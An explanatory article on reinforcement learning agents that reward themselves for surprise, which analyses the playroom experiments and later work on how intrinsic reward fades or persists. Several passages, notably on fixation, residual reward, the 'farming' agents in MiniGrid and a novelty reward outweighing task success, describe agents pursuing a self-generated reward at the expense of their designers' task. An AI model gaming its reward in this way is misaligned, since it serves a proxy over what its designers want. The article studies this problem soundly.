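# Fixation on Trivial Events in Reinforcement Learning Agents That Reward Themselves

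## Background: why build an agent that rewards itself

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts on its surroundings and receives a number, the reward signal, that scores how well it is doing. It learns to act in ways that bring more reward. Designers normally write the rule that produces the reward for a single task. For example, a backgammon agent gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

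Some agents generate part of their own reward, usually when an event surprises them. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis trace this line of work to the early 1990s, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave reinforcement learning agents a rough equivalent of curiosity. The aim is for an agent to learn widely useful skills before it is given a task. But surprising events aren't always useful. An agent that rewards itself for surprise may keep flicking a light switch after it has nothing left to learn from it, even though this is of no use to its designers.

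### How an agent learns from reward

At each time step the agent observes a state, which is a description of its situation, and chooses an action. The rule that links states to actions is its policy. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012) stresses that the reward signal is only a score. It comes from a source called the critic and rates what the agent did, without indicating what it should have done. In many problems the score is zero at nearly every step, and a different value arrives only after a long run of actions.

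The most widely studied agents cope with that delay by learning to predict reward. They learn a value function, which estimates the total future reward that follows from a state or an action. Later reward counts for less because it is multiplied by the discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of its size when γ = 0.9 and about 90 percent when γ = 0.99. The learning rate, α, is the fraction by which an estimate moves toward each new observation.

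Q-learning, the update rule that Barto, Singh and Lewis use in their experiments, puts these pieces together:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, b) ]

Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s, r is the reward, and s′ is the next state. The last term is the estimated value of the best action b in s′. Suppose the agent values pressing a certain button at 2. It presses the button, receives a reward of 1, and lands in a state whose best action it values at 5. With γ = 0.9, the updated target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 2 to 5.5 and becomes 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 2.35.

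This rule works the same way wherever r comes from. A won game and an unexpected noise both raise the value of the preceding action, and further updates also raise the value of the actions that led up to it. Barto quotes Schmidhuber as saying in 1991 that the mechanism behind ordinary goal-directed learning can also implement curiosity, with no separate system. To build an agent that rewards itself, then, a designer mainly has to decide what should trigger the reward.

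### What the designers took from psychology

Psychologists call motivation extrinsic when a person acts for a separate outcome, such as a prize or a high grade, and intrinsic when the person does something for its own sake. The idea of intrinsic motivation gained support as evidence accumulated against Clark Hull's drive theory, which traced all behaviour to bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, or to things an animal had learned to associate with them. Barto recounts some of that evidence. Under certain conditions, hungry rats explored an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked for hours at a mechanical puzzle and learned to unlatch it without food or water as a reward.

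Two observations count against the possible defence of Hull that exploring became pleasant through association with food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned many such associations. A learned association also weakens unless the animal keeps meeting the original reward alongside it, whereas the chance to explore keeps motivating animals without this repeated pairing.

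The simplest fix was to add a curiosity drive or a manipulation drive to Hull's list. In a 1959 paper, the psychologist Robert White objected that this would stretch the notion of a drive beyond recognition. The urge to explore answers no bodily deficit, and it tends to fade rather than end in a climax, as hunger does with a meal. White proposed grouping such urges under competence, by which he meant effective interaction with the environment, and he called the motive behind them effectance. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) point to a forerunner in Robert Woodworth, who in 1918 linked much spontaneous activity to the "pleasure of being a cause".

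White's observation that exploration has no climax poses a problem for engineers. A robot stops seeking a charging station when its battery is full, but the search for new experience has no such end point, so some other process has to end each bout of exploration.

White said less about which experiences arouse interest. Daniel Berlyne, the psychologist who studied this question most, named novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity. He also proposed that moderate novelty appeals most, because beyond some point its unpleasant effect outweighs its pleasant one. On this account, interest follows an inverted U as novelty increases, with boredom at the low end and confusion at the high end.

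An experiment from 1957 suggests how such a preference could keep an animal moving. William Dember, Robert Earl and Noel Paradise put rats, one at a time, in a figure-eight runway. One loop had horizontal stripes, so a running rat's view stayed nearly constant, and the other had vertical stripes, so the view kept changing. Rats that first preferred the horizontal loop later spent most of their time in the vertical one, but rats that first preferred the vertical loop rarely switched. Dember and Earl proposed that experience makes a stimulus simpler for the animal, so its preference drifts toward something slightly more complex.

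The evidence for the inverted U is weaker than its fame suggests. In one experiment in *Berlyne Revisited*, a study of paintings and music, 77 women who were not musicians rated 92 short musical excerpts. After the researchers controlled for familiarity, ratings of beauty peaked at moderate complexity, but as complexity rose, pleasantness fell slightly and liking increased. Rating music also differs from an animal's choice of where to explore, so the hypothesis is better treated as a source of design ideas than as a law that a machine should follow.

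In *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills* (2004), Barto, Singh and Chentanez adopted White's competence as their goal. For the reward, they took surprise from Berlyne's list and described it as merely a starting point. They also wrote that an agent should find it aversive to explore regions it is not yet ready to learn about, but the reward they built does not fall in such regions. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Chentanez, Barto and Singh, 2004) gives the full algorithm, in which the intrinsic reward is largest when the agent least expected the event.

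The designers want an agent that can control its environment, but they reward it for failing to predict what happens there. Seeking this reward often helps the agent gain control, since returning to a surprising event gives it practice in bringing the event about, but this isn't guaranteed. Because prediction errors bring reward, the agent also has a reason to seek them out, unlike the many learning programs that use such errors only to correct their predictions.

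### The critic inside the organism

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning shows an agent sending actions to an environment. The environment contains the critic and sends back states and rewards. In this picture, all reward seems to come from outside the agent, so the idea of an agent rewarding itself makes little sense.

Barto, Singh and Chentanez redrew the diagram by splitting the environment into an external part, the world of objects and events, and an internal part, which contains the critic. They grouped the internal environment with the agent and called the two together an "organism". The agent in the narrow sense is only the component that learns from reward. The critic lies outside that component but inside the animal or robot, much as the circuits that generate reward signals lie inside an animal's brain. A pat on the head can still be rewarding, but the internal environment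 has to convert it into a reward signal.

On this view, all reward is intrinsic, as Barto and Şimşek (2005) put it in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*. The internal environment can include the agent's memories, its predictions and even its current policy, and the critic may use any of them to compute reward. The same flash of light can therefore earn a large reward on Monday and almost none on Friday, because the agent's predictions have changed. However, Barto notes that the learning component cannot completely control the critic's output.

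If all reward arises inside the organism, we cannot distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic reward by where it arises. Barto, Singh and Lewis explain that both kinds have internal and external causes, since the reward from food depends on how hungry the animal is and the reward from curiosity depends on events in the world. Barto and Şimşek distinguished them by purpose. Extrinsic reward comes from a problem-specific reward function, which designers write so that the agent will solve a particular problem, while intrinsic reward comes from a problem-independent function, which designers write to help the agent learn a wide class of problems.

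Barto later softened this distinction. By 2012, partly because of simulations in which his group searched for the reward functions that served agents best, he held that extrinsic and intrinsic reward lie on a continuum with no clean division. It runs from reward for behaviour that bears immediately on evolutionary success, such as eating, toward reward for behaviour whose benefits come later and less reliably, such as play. He still thought the two terms worth keeping, and the 2005 definition remains handier for separating the parts of a machine's reward. But the continuum reveals a risk. For a machine, the counterpart of evolutionary success is whatever its designers built it to do, and intrinsic reward is by nature less closely tied to that.

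### What the designers gain and what they give up

Researchers hope that agents that reward themselves will save labour. Writing a good reward function for each new problem can take considerable ingenuity, and Barto, Singh and Chentanez argued that one general motivational system should make most of that work unnecessary. The larger benefit would be reusable skills. An agent that already knows how to open doors and work switches can combine those skills to do a new task, instead of starting from single movements. Barto adds that such an agent could use its idle time to prepare for problems that nobody has posed yet.

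They call a skill an option and liken it to a subroutine. An option has a policy, a set of states in which it can start, and a rule for when it ends. An option for turning on a light might start anywhere in a room, guide the agent to the switch, and end when the light comes on. Its policy responds to what happens on the way, so the agent's movements are not fixed in advance. In most earlier work, designers supplied options by hand. In the 2004 design, the agent creates an option for itself the first time it meets a salient event, which is one its designers built it to notice, such as a change in light or sound.

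Each option comes with an option model, the agent's prediction of where the option will end, how soon, and with how much reward. Barto and Şimşek fold the first two into a single number. For an option o that starts in state s, the model's entry for ending in state s′ is

P(s′ | s, o) = Σ γᵏ · p(s′, k)

where p(s′, k) is the probability that the option ends in s′ after exactly k steps, and the sum runs over all k from 1 upward. With γ = 0.9, an option that always reaches the lit room in three steps scores 0.73. If it takes three steps half the time and ten steps the other half, it scores 0.54. A high number means a quick and dependable skill.

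To get these benefits, the designers give up direct control over what the agent pursues. They choose the general conditions for reward, and the agent's experience determines which events meet them. Barto, Singh and Chentanez accepted that some of the resulting skills would be useless. Later learning on real tasks would show which skills had value, so intrinsic reward only had to pick candidates reasonably well. This tradeoff is reasonable as long as a useless skill wastes no more than the time the agent spent learning it.

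The problem is worse if the agent does not stop. Fixation is the continued pursuit of an event after it no longer helps with either learning or the designers' task. Repetition alone does not prove fixation. In the playroom, the small simulated world where Barto's group first tried these ideas, the agent kept flicking the light switch after the switch had lost most of its reward, because light was a step towards turning on music. Slow progress on one task is not proof either, since Barto and Şimşek expected time spent on general skills to delay success on any particular problem. But they also reported that their agents persisted with a salient event long after learning to produce it. They called this pattern "obsessive-compulsive", though they declined to offer it as a theory of the human disorder.

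Fixation is closely tied to reward misspecification, a mismatch between the reward an agent is trained on and what its designers want. Barto and Şimşek described this mismatch, without using the term, when they wrote that intrinsic rewards "effectively re-define the problem" the agent is solving, so that it may pursue its intrinsic goals at the expense of the extrinsic ones. Such an agent can be learning perfectly well, in that it gets better at collecting the reward it receives, even though that reward is for the wrong thing.

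The designers saw early that the agent might fixate on trivial events. They wrote that intrinsic reward should dimin­ish as the agent repeats the activity that generates it, and they expected the agent to then turn to something else. Whether it does depends on how surprise becomes reward, how reward becomes value, and how quickly each fades.

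## How a surprising event becomes something the agent pursues

The 2004 algorithm repeats a short series of updates at every time step, and these lead the agent to pursue an event that surprised it. The updates are easiest to follow in the playroom, where Chentanez and colleagues first ran the algorithm.

### The playroom

The playroom is a five-by-five grid. It holds a light switch, a ball, a bell, a toy monkey, and two movable blocks that double as buttons. The agent has an eye, a hand, and a visual marker, and it senses which objects are under each. It can move its eye one square at a time, send it to a random object, or bring it to the hand or the marker. It can also bring the hand or the marker to the eye. When the eye and the hand are both on the relevant object, the agent can flick the switch, press a block, or kick the ball in a straight line to the marker.

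The objects affect one another. The blue block turns music on and the red block turns it off, but both look grey in the dark. A block moves to a random neighbouring square when the agent pushes it. If the ball hits the bell, the bell rings once and then moves too. The monkey makes frightened sounds only if the bell rings while the room is dark and the music is playing.

The designers chose these rules so that some events would be much harder to cause than others. Turning on the light takes three actions, while making the monkey cry takes fourteen in the right order.

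| Steps | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Moves its eye to the switch, brings its hand to the eye, flicks the switch | Light on |
| 4–6 | Finds the blue block with its eye, brings its hand there, presses the block | Music on |
| 7–9 | Returns its eye to the switch, brings its hand there, flicks the switch | Light off |
| 10–14 | Finds the bell, puts the marker on it, finds the ball, moves its hand there, kicks | Bell rings and the monkey cries |

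The agent needs the light on to pick out the blue block, but it then has to turn the light off because the monkey stays silent in a lit room. Random actions rarely produce the whole sequence. An agent that already has options for the four results in the table needs only four decisions.

### From the first flick to a reward

At the start, the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another, so it acts at random. Its designers have hardwired it to treat changes in light and sound as salient events. Eventually the agent happens to flick the switch, and the light comes on.

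The agent has no option for this event yet, so it creates one and adds it to a store of skills. At first, the option's only starting state is the one just before the light came on, and the option ends in the state just after. Whenever the agent moves into a starting state from a state outside the set, it adds that earlier state to the set. An option that could at first start only with the hand on the switch therefore becomes available from other parts of the room.

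Along with the option, the agent creates an option model, which at first predicts nothing. The intrinsic reward comes from this model:

rⁱ = τ · [ 1 − P(s′ | s) ]

Here s is the state before the event and s′ is the state in which the event occurs. P is the score that the event's option model gives to ending in s′ when the option starts in s, and τ is the intrinsic weight. On the first flick, P is 0 and the reward is τ, its maximum. If P later rises to 0.6, the reward falls to 0.4τ.

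The agent can receive intrinsic reward only when one of the salient events on the designers' list occurs. It gets nothing for moving its eye to an unfamiliar square, however poorly it predicted what it would find. It also gets nothing for a flick that fails to turn on the light, even if it had come to expect the light.

Chentanez and colleagues modelled this reward on cells that release dopamine, a brain chemical that researchers have long linked to learning from reward. These cells fire in a brief burst at a striking new sight or sound, as they do at an unexpected reward, and the response fades as the stimulus becomes familiar. Chentanez and colleagues acknowledged that surprise at salient events could not explain why many kinds of exploration are interesting.

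The agent improves the model by comparing the model's prediction with what happens next. When the agent takes the action that the option would have chosen and this ends the option in s′, the agent moves the model's score for s′ toward γ, because the outcome is one step away. If the action does not end the option, the agent moves each score toward γ times the score for the same outcome from the next state. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the first flick raises the score for the lit room from 0 to 0.09, so the next identical flick earns slightly less reward.

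### What the reward changes and what it leaves alone

The agent keeps two kinds of value function. One is the behaviour value function, Q_B, which the agent uses to choose actions and options. It usually takes the one with the highest value, and occasionally picks one at random. Each option also has its own value function, which determines how the agent carries out that option.

The agent uses intrinsic reward only to update its behaviour value function. The update follows the Q-learning rule given earlier, but r is now the sum of the extrinsic and intrinsic rewards.

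Suppose that all values start at 0, with τ = 1, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and that there is no extrinsic reward. The first flick earns an intrinsic reward of 1, so the value of flicking rises to 0.1. Every other action in that state is still worth 0, and flicking becomes the agent's first choice there. The next time the agent moves its hand to the switch in the dark, that move gains a little value as well, namely 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. With further repetitions the value spreads back to earlier moves, and the agent begins to head for the switch from elsewhere in the room. (The printed algorithm actually adds each reward to the value of the action taken just after the event. The flick then gains its share on a later visit, which slows the process by a step.)

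The agent can also choose whole options, and it values them by planning with their models:

Q_B(s, o) ← (1 − α) · Q_B(s, o) + α · [ R(s, o) + Σ P(x | s, o) · max Q_B(x, b) ]

R(s, o) is the extrinsic reward the agent expects while carrying out option o, and the sum runs over the states x where the option might end. Suppose the light-on option always reaches the lit room in three steps, which gives it a score of 0.73. If the best choice in the lit room has a value of 2 and there is no extrinsic reward on the way, a single update moves the value of the entire three-step option toward 1.46.

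The light-on option learns its own policy from a fixed reward for ending successfully, plus any extrinsic reward along the way. It receives no reward for surprise. If the fixed reward is 1 and γ = 0.9, an action that leads to the light in three steps is worth 0.73, and one that leads there in five steps is worth 0.59, so the option learns the shorter route. Because the option's values do not depend on surprise, the agent can still turn on the light after the intrinsic reward for it fades.

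Barto and Şimşek explain that the agent needs both signals because it has to "want" to bring the event about. In earlier methods for creating options, the agent rewarded an option for reaching its target, but this reward did not directly affect what the agent chose to do, so it might have waited a long time before practising a new skill. Intrinsic reward changes the agent's choices, so that it concentrates on the event and refines the skill quickly.

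Practice also improves skills that the agent is not using at the time. After each action, the agent updates every option that could have chosen the same action. If it moves its hand to the switch while trying to make the monkey cry, it also updates the light-on option.

### An error in the printed algorithm

For the reward to fade, the light-on model has to learn from the occasions when the light comes on. The printed algorithm seems to rule this out. Its loop for updating the models runs over every option o ≠ oₑ, where oₑ is the option for the event that has just occurred. Read literally, the loop skips the light-on model whenever the light comes on. The agent has no other way to learn that a flick in the dark leads to a lit room, so P would stay at 0 for that step and every such flick would earn the full reward τ forever.

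Chentanez and colleagues describe a different procedure in their text, where the agent updates all its options and their models simultaneously and the reward diminishes as the model improves. Their results also show the reward diminishing. The condition in the listing also appears in an earlier draft of their paper, so it was not a last-minute misprint. Soni and Singh reprinted it in *Reinforcement Learning of Hierarchical Skills on the Sony Aibo robot*, although they state in the same paper that the agent updates the model for the event's own option. The condition is probably a mistake in the listing, and the written description is the better guide to what the program did.

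### What happened in the playroom

The agent learned the easy events first, such as turning the light on and off. It did this "a large number of times" before it became bored, as the researchers put it, and moved on to other events. It then learned the harder skills fairly quickly. It received only a few intrinsic rewards for the monkey's cries before it had learned to produce them, because it could build on the options it already had. Chentanez and colleagues inspected the policies of the more complex options and confirmed that they were hierarchical.

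As training went on, the agent needed fewer actions to bring about each of four events (light, music, bell and monkey), and the number fell sooner for the easier events. The plot of these counts covers about 25 million actions, which is a lot of experience for a room of 25 squares.

Later, the agent flicked the switch as a step toward harder events, since it needed light to find the blue block and darkness to make the monkey cry. The agent's next action distinguishes this use from fixation, because a fixated agent would flick the switch again rather than go on to a task such as finding the blue block.

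Soni and Singh saw a similar pattern on a physical robot, the dog-shaped Sony Aibo. They put it in a play area with a ball and a loudspeaker, and made three events salient: capturing the ball, reaching the sound, and reaching the sound with the ball. As the intrinsic reward for reaching the sound without the ball declined, the robot turned to bringing the ball along. It kept capturing the ball throughout the experiment because it had to capture the ball to bring it to the sound.

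### Faster learning, with two possible causes

Chentanez and colleagues also tested whether self-generated reward helps with a task. They gave extrinsic reward only when the monkey cried out, and compared two agents that started with no knowledge of the task. One learned from the extrinsic reward alone, and the other also used the intrinsic reward mechanism. They measured the number of steps between extrinsic rewards, averaged over 100 runs. The agent that rewarded itself reached the extrinsic reward much faster.

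However, the faster agent had both intrinsic reward and a collection of skills, and either could explain its advantage. Four good options would shorten the fourteen-step task even for an agent that received no reward for surprise. Setting τ = 0 would have allowed a cleaner test. The agent creates an option when a salient event first occurs, whatever the value of τ, so it would still have built skills, but without rewarding itself for surprise. Barto and Şimşek made a comparison of this kind the following year.

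The robot experiment has the same weakness. The robot's task was to capture the ball, take it to the loudspeaker and then take it to the person, who patted the robot on the back as a reward. In one condition Soni and Singh specified no salient events, so the robot received no intrinsic reward and learned no new options. In another it received intrinsic reward and learned new options. They concluded that learning the options did not significantly impede the task. But the new options could have helped the robot enough to hide any harm from the intrinsic reward, and they show only one timeline of up to about 30 minutes for each condition.

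### How later agents use the same idea

Researchers still build agents that turn striking moments into skills, though many of these agents now detect such moments without a hand-written list of events. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of skill-learning methods by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), describes an approach that Şimşek and Barto published in the same year as the playroom work. The agent divides the average novelty of the states that follow a given state by the average novelty of the states that came before it. One way to score a state's novelty is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to it. If the agent has visited the earlier states 100 times each and the later ones four times each, the averages are 0.1 and 0.5, and the ratio is 5. A high ratio suggests that the given state leads to unexplored territory, as a doorway might, and the agent creates an option for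 reaching it.

*Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) credits the playroom algorithm with the idea of creating a skill, or option, when novelty spikes. The paper's agent creates one when the most novel state in a stretch of exploration scores more than one standard deviation above the running average. It then estimates which parts of the image made the state novel, and builds an option to reproduce only those parts. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare rewards, and in two simpler worlds, this agent outperformed agents without options. It also outperformed an agent whose options were built to reproduce the whole image.

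This agent scores each option by the extrinsic reward it expects along the way plus the value of exploring from where the option ends. It then picks an option at random, with probability proportional to its score, so it picks an option that scores 3 three times as often as one that scores 1. The agent therefore pursues a state mainly for what it might find beyond that state, whereas the playroom agent is rewarded for the event itself. This should make the agent less likely to fixate on a dead end, but it can still learn useless skills. Bagaria and colleagues report that some of their agent's options depended on features it could not control, such as moving enemies.

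### Repetition is part of the design

An agent that flicks a switch over and over in the playroom is doing what its designers intended. Barto and colleagues were thinking of children at play, who notice that they can make something interesting happen, repeat it until they do it efficiently, and then get bored. In the algorithm, repetition supplies data that improves the option's policy and its model, and the better model then reduces the reward. Repetition that might look like fixation to an observer should therefore end as the agent learns from it.

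The designers didn't specify when the agent should stop pursuing the event. Barto and colleagues wrote that the number of repetitions depends on the learning rate and on the details of the agent's current value function. Neither measures how well the agent has learned to cause the event or how useful that skill will be. The agent could therefore stop too early or continue much longer than it needs to, and the algorithm has no separate test to detect either mistake.

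In one early experiment, an agent stopped pursuing some salient events. Stout, Konidaris and Barto (2005) ran a closely related version of the algorithm in a simulation of two rooms joined by a door. Panels on the walls controlled the light and the door, and the second room held a battery charger. The agent started in the dark and could not see the door panel until it turned on the light. Within 25,000 steps, it learned to turn on the light, open the door and charge itself. It also learned that turning the light off and closing the door were not worth the effort, although the designers had made changes in light and sound salient here too.

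The researchers called these results very preliminary, and the agent had reasons besides boredom to drop the two events. It received a small penalty at every step and an extrinsic reward for charging. Chentanez and colleagues describe no such penalty or reward in their first playroom experiment, where the agent would leave the switch only if the value of flicking it fell below the value of doing something else.

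## How interest fades with repetition, and what keeps it alive

The 2004 formula determines how fast the reward for flicking the light switch falls and where it stops, but Chentanez and colleagues do not give the values of α, γ and τ that they used. The figures below are therefore calculated from the formula with plausible values, not measured in the playroom. They follow the written description of the algorithm rather than the faulty listing.

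### A reward that never reaches zero

Suppose that a single flick always turns on the light, and that the agent flicks from the same state each time. Whenever the light comes on, the score in the option model moves a fraction α of the way toward γ. Before the nth occurrence the model has learned from n − 1 earlier ones, so its score is γ[1 − (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]. The nth reward is then

rₙ = τ · [ (1 − γ) + γ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ ]

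With γ = 0.99, the reward falls as follows:

| Occurrence | Reward if α = 0.1 | Reward if α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | τ | τ |
| 5th | 0.66τ | 0.96τ |
| 10th | 0.39τ | 0.91τ |
| 20th | 0.14τ | 0.83τ |
| 50th | 0.016τ | 0.62τ |
| 100th | 0.010τ | 0.38τ |
| Limit | 0.01τ | 0.01τ |

The second term in the brackets fades with repetition, but the first, 1 − γ, stays at 0.01 however often the light comes on. Option models include the discount, so even a certain outcome one step away can score no higher than γ. The agent therefore keeps receiving 1 percent of the original reward for an event it predicts perfectly.

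The fading part totals γτ/α over all occurrences, which is 9.9τ when α = 0.1 and 99τ when α = 0.01. An agent that learns a tenth as fast therefore collects ten times as much reward from the same event before it habituates. The algorithm uses one learning rate throughout, so a designer who lowers it to make the value estimates steadier also prolongs the agent's interest in the switch.

### What the residue is worth

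In the playroom, turning the light on and turning it off are both salient events, so an agent with its eye and hand on the switch can cause one at every step. After full habituation, each flick earns a reward of (1 − γ)τ. The discounted value of an endless series of these rewards is (1 − γ)τ / (1 − γ) = τ, whatever the discount factor γ.

By comparison, an extrinsic reward R that the agent can earn every 14 steps, the time it takes to make the monkey cry, is worth γ¹³R / (1 − γ¹⁴), or about 6.7R with γ = 0.99. Permanent toggling is worth more only if τ exceeds about 6.7R. The true threshold is somewhat higher, because the agent also earns small residues from the salient events on the way to the monkey. In this case, the residue poses little risk if the designer keeps τ well below R.

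However, the margin depends heavily on γ. With γ = 0.9, toggling is still worth τ, but the monkey is worth only about 0.33R, so an intrinsic weight of a third of R is enough to make the switch the better choice. An agent that discounts the future steeply is more likely to choose a small immediate reward over a larger delayed one.

The comparison also applies only if the agent has already found the extrinsic reward. If it has not, or if there is none, it can weigh the switch only against other intrinsic rewards. Once all of these have fallen to the same residual level, the best choice is the event that the agent can repeat fastest, which in the playroom is the light. Events with partly random outcomes are an exception, because they keep a larger reward. Replacing the 1 in the reward formula with γ would remove the residual reward, since a perfectly predicted event one step away would then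 earn zero.

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a persistent intrinsic reward may bias the agent's final policy. Some designers now limit this bias by fixing the ratio of intrinsic reward to task reward. *Venture* (2026) describes a novelty reward for robot policies that act on images and instructions. The reward shrinks as states become familiar, but the policy still receives it after solving the task. *Venture* sets the reward's weight so that an average episode earns a tenth as much from novelty as from one success. Over the next four rounds of training, the projected share fell to between 0.04 and 0.05.

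The method measures novelty against running statistics of what the policy has recently seen, and the ratio was sensitive to their starting values. When the statistics started from a standard default instead, the projected novelty return from the fifth round on was 2.3 to 2.9 times the reward for a success. A policy could then earn more from novelty than from succeeding at its task, the opposite of what the designers had intended.

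### An agent that stopped turning off the light

The two-room experiment by Stout, Konidaris and Barto offers a rough check on these calculations. Every 250 steps, they returned the simulated robot to a random place in the dark first room, so it had to turn on the light and open the door again to reach the charger.

The plots show that intrinsic reward dropped exponentially as each event became predictable, as the formula implies. The robot was reliably turning the light on and off by about step 2,500 and discovered how to open the door and charge itself around step 12,500. Predicted events continued to produce small intrinsic rewards until the end of the run, but these did not keep the robot at the switch.

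The charging reward is a better explanation than the small penalty at every step for why the robot gave up turning off the light and closing the door. Turning off the light took time the robot could have spent at the charger, and it needed the light on to get there. The light still came on regularly late in the run, but only because each reset put the robot back in the dark. The penalty cannot explain the change by itself, because it lowered the value of every behaviour by the same amount. The robot received it whatever it did and could not end the episode early to avoid it. The experiment supports only the conclusion that a residue need not cause fixation when the agent has learned of a better reward. We cannot tell from it what the robot would have done without a charger.

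### Old events in new states

So far the agent has flicked the switch from a single state. The 2004 agent stores its predictions in a table with a separate entry for each state, so what it learns in one state does not carry over to another. Chentanez and colleagues noticed that a familiar event therefore generated intrinsic reward again when it occurred in a state new to the agent, and they described the agent as "surprised".

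Many of these differences have nothing to do with the event. The playroom agent senses which object is under its visual marker, and the marker does not affect the switch. The marker can rest on any of six objects or on none, so the same flick has seven versions, each with its own fading reward.

Each irrelevant feature that can be on or off doubles the number of versions. Ten such features give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and the light can be fully surprising in each, so the total fading reward rises from 9.9τ to about 10,100τ. If the features change at random, the average reward takes about 9,700 flicks, instead of ten, to fall to 0.39τ. To an observer, the agent would seem not to habituate, although it habituates normally within each state.

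An agent can also choose activities that supply it with new states. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses a small world in which an agent can either inspect something informative or keep a display active. Its bonus is one over the square root of the number of times it has seen an observation. Inspection produces at most two kinds of observation that count toward the bonus, while the display keeps producing new labels. Over a long enough period, the agent therefore gets a larger bonus from collecting labels than from learning what inspection would reveal.

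Animals also start responding again to familiar events in new surroundings. In *Environmental Context Modulates Habituation of Visually Evoked Defensive Behavior*, Qi, Treloar and colleagues (2026) put mice in a box under a screen on which a black disk swept past, imitating a bird of prey. Mice that had seen no disks froze in 92.5 percent of trials. After 130 sweeps in nine minutes, other mice froze in only 30 percent, and this habituation lasted at least a week. When the researchers changed the patterns on the walls and the texture of the floor, habituated mice froze in 89 percent of trials. They largely ignored the disk again once they were back in the original box.

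But the mice stayed habituated when the disk crossed the screen in another direction, so they did not treat every difference as a new situation. A table-based agent would have to learn each direction from scratch if direction were part of its state.

*Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) gives the example of a bedside clock whose owner sleeps through the ticking in the bedroom but lies awake when the same clock is beside the sofa. The psychologist Allan Wagner proposed that the place becomes a cue for the sound, so the sound is less expected elsewhere. The agent's problem is similar, in that its predictions depend on both the stimulus and the setting.

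Rats show the effect when a stimulus interrupts their licking, but apparently not in their startle reflex. In some cases, the explanation may just be that a strange place makes the animal more alert. In one experiment, rats turned toward a familiar flashing light again in a new place, but not if they had first had time to get used to the place. Alertness is a less likely explanation for the mice, because they still froze in 85 percent of trials on a second visit to the changed box some days later. However, one earlier session may not have been enough to make the box familiar.

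### Interest that returns after a rest

Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019), in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, discuss a standard list of ten features of habituation in animals. Some of these also appear in the 2004 agent. In animals, the response often falls exponentially, and it levels off at a value that may or may not be zero, so the agent's residual interest has a biological counterpart.

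Two other features of habituation have no counterpart in the agent. In spontaneous recovery, the response returns at least partly when the stimulus stops for a while. In dishabituation, a different stimulus revives the response to the first one. The playroom agent's prediction for the light changes only when the agent acts. If it left the switch alone for a million steps, the next flick from a familiar state would earn no more reward than the last, even if the agent rang the bell in between. The spacing of repetitions also affects habituation in animals, while the agent's reward depends only on the number of repetitions. The comparison is also inexact because biologists measure behaviour, whereas the formula describes reward, and behaviour can lag behind reward.

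Recovery makes sense when the world can change. *Habituation as optimal filtering* (Gershman, 2024) models an animal that uses noisy signals to estimate whether something in its surroundings exceeds a danger threshold. Repeated mild signals make it confident that there is no danger, so it stops responding. Without fresh signals its uncertainty grows, and the response returns. An agent in the playroom has little to gain from recovery because the rules there never change, but an occasional check would be useful in a house where somebody might rewire the switch.

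If interest in an event recovers over time, the agent may keep returning to it forever. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this kind of reward in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid-world puzzles. The agent had "needs" to see new views, pick up objects and open doors. Each need grew at every step, and the agent earned reward by reducing it. In one puzzle, DoorKey, the agent had to unlock a door with a key and then reach a goal. Metoyer counted a run as "farming" if the agent collected reward for repeated pick-ups or door movements more than five times per episode.

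Agents farmed more often when their needs returned faster. At the two slowest rates, where a need took 640 or 160 steps to grow from empty to full, no agent farmed in 20 runs. Four of 20 farmed when a need took 60 steps, 9 when it took 40, and 18 when it took 30. Yet farming was a poor way to earn even the intrinsic reward. Agents recorded at a still faster rate kept one need low while the other two stayed close to their maximum, and their intrinsic return was negative. Another behaviour would have earned more intrinsic reward, but they failed to learn it. The recovery of interest therefore led them to learn fixation even though it was not the best policy.

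The result did not carry over to a second puzzle, KeyCorridor. At the fastest rate there, agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training, with a median peak of 28 times per episode, but by the end nearly all had stopped and every run solved the puzzle. In DoorKey, farming with a fading bonus also disappeared when Metoyer switched off a common rescaling step in the learning algorithm, while a constant bonus still produced farming in all 20 runs, at about 297 pick-ups per episode. Fading rewards offered some protection, but the amount depended on the task and the training method.

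Designers disagree about whether interest should return. *Deep Curiosity Search* (2018) deliberately restores it by rewarding an agent for visiting each part of an Atari game once per playthrough. A hallway the agent crossed in one playthrough becomes interesting again in the next, which helps if the agent must cross it to use something it has since learned. The paper also considers letting old visits fade gradually from the count, but notes that which states should regain interest, and when, depends on the task.

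*Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) takes the opposite position for agents that explore software. A state must never count as new after the first visit, because otherwise the agent can collect reward by cycling through a few states. The agent earns reward only when it triggers program code that has not run before, so the reward falls to zero after one occurrence. But this also gives the agent no reason to practise, which was the purpose of repetition in the playroom. Resetting interest between games is a compromise, since it limits how often the agent can be rewarded for the same place within each game.

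### Forgetting as a source of surprise

Many current agents replace the table with a neural network, which can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones. This avoids some needless fresh starts, but a network can lose old predictions while it learns new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. When prediction error is the reward, forgetting makes a familiar state rewarding again.

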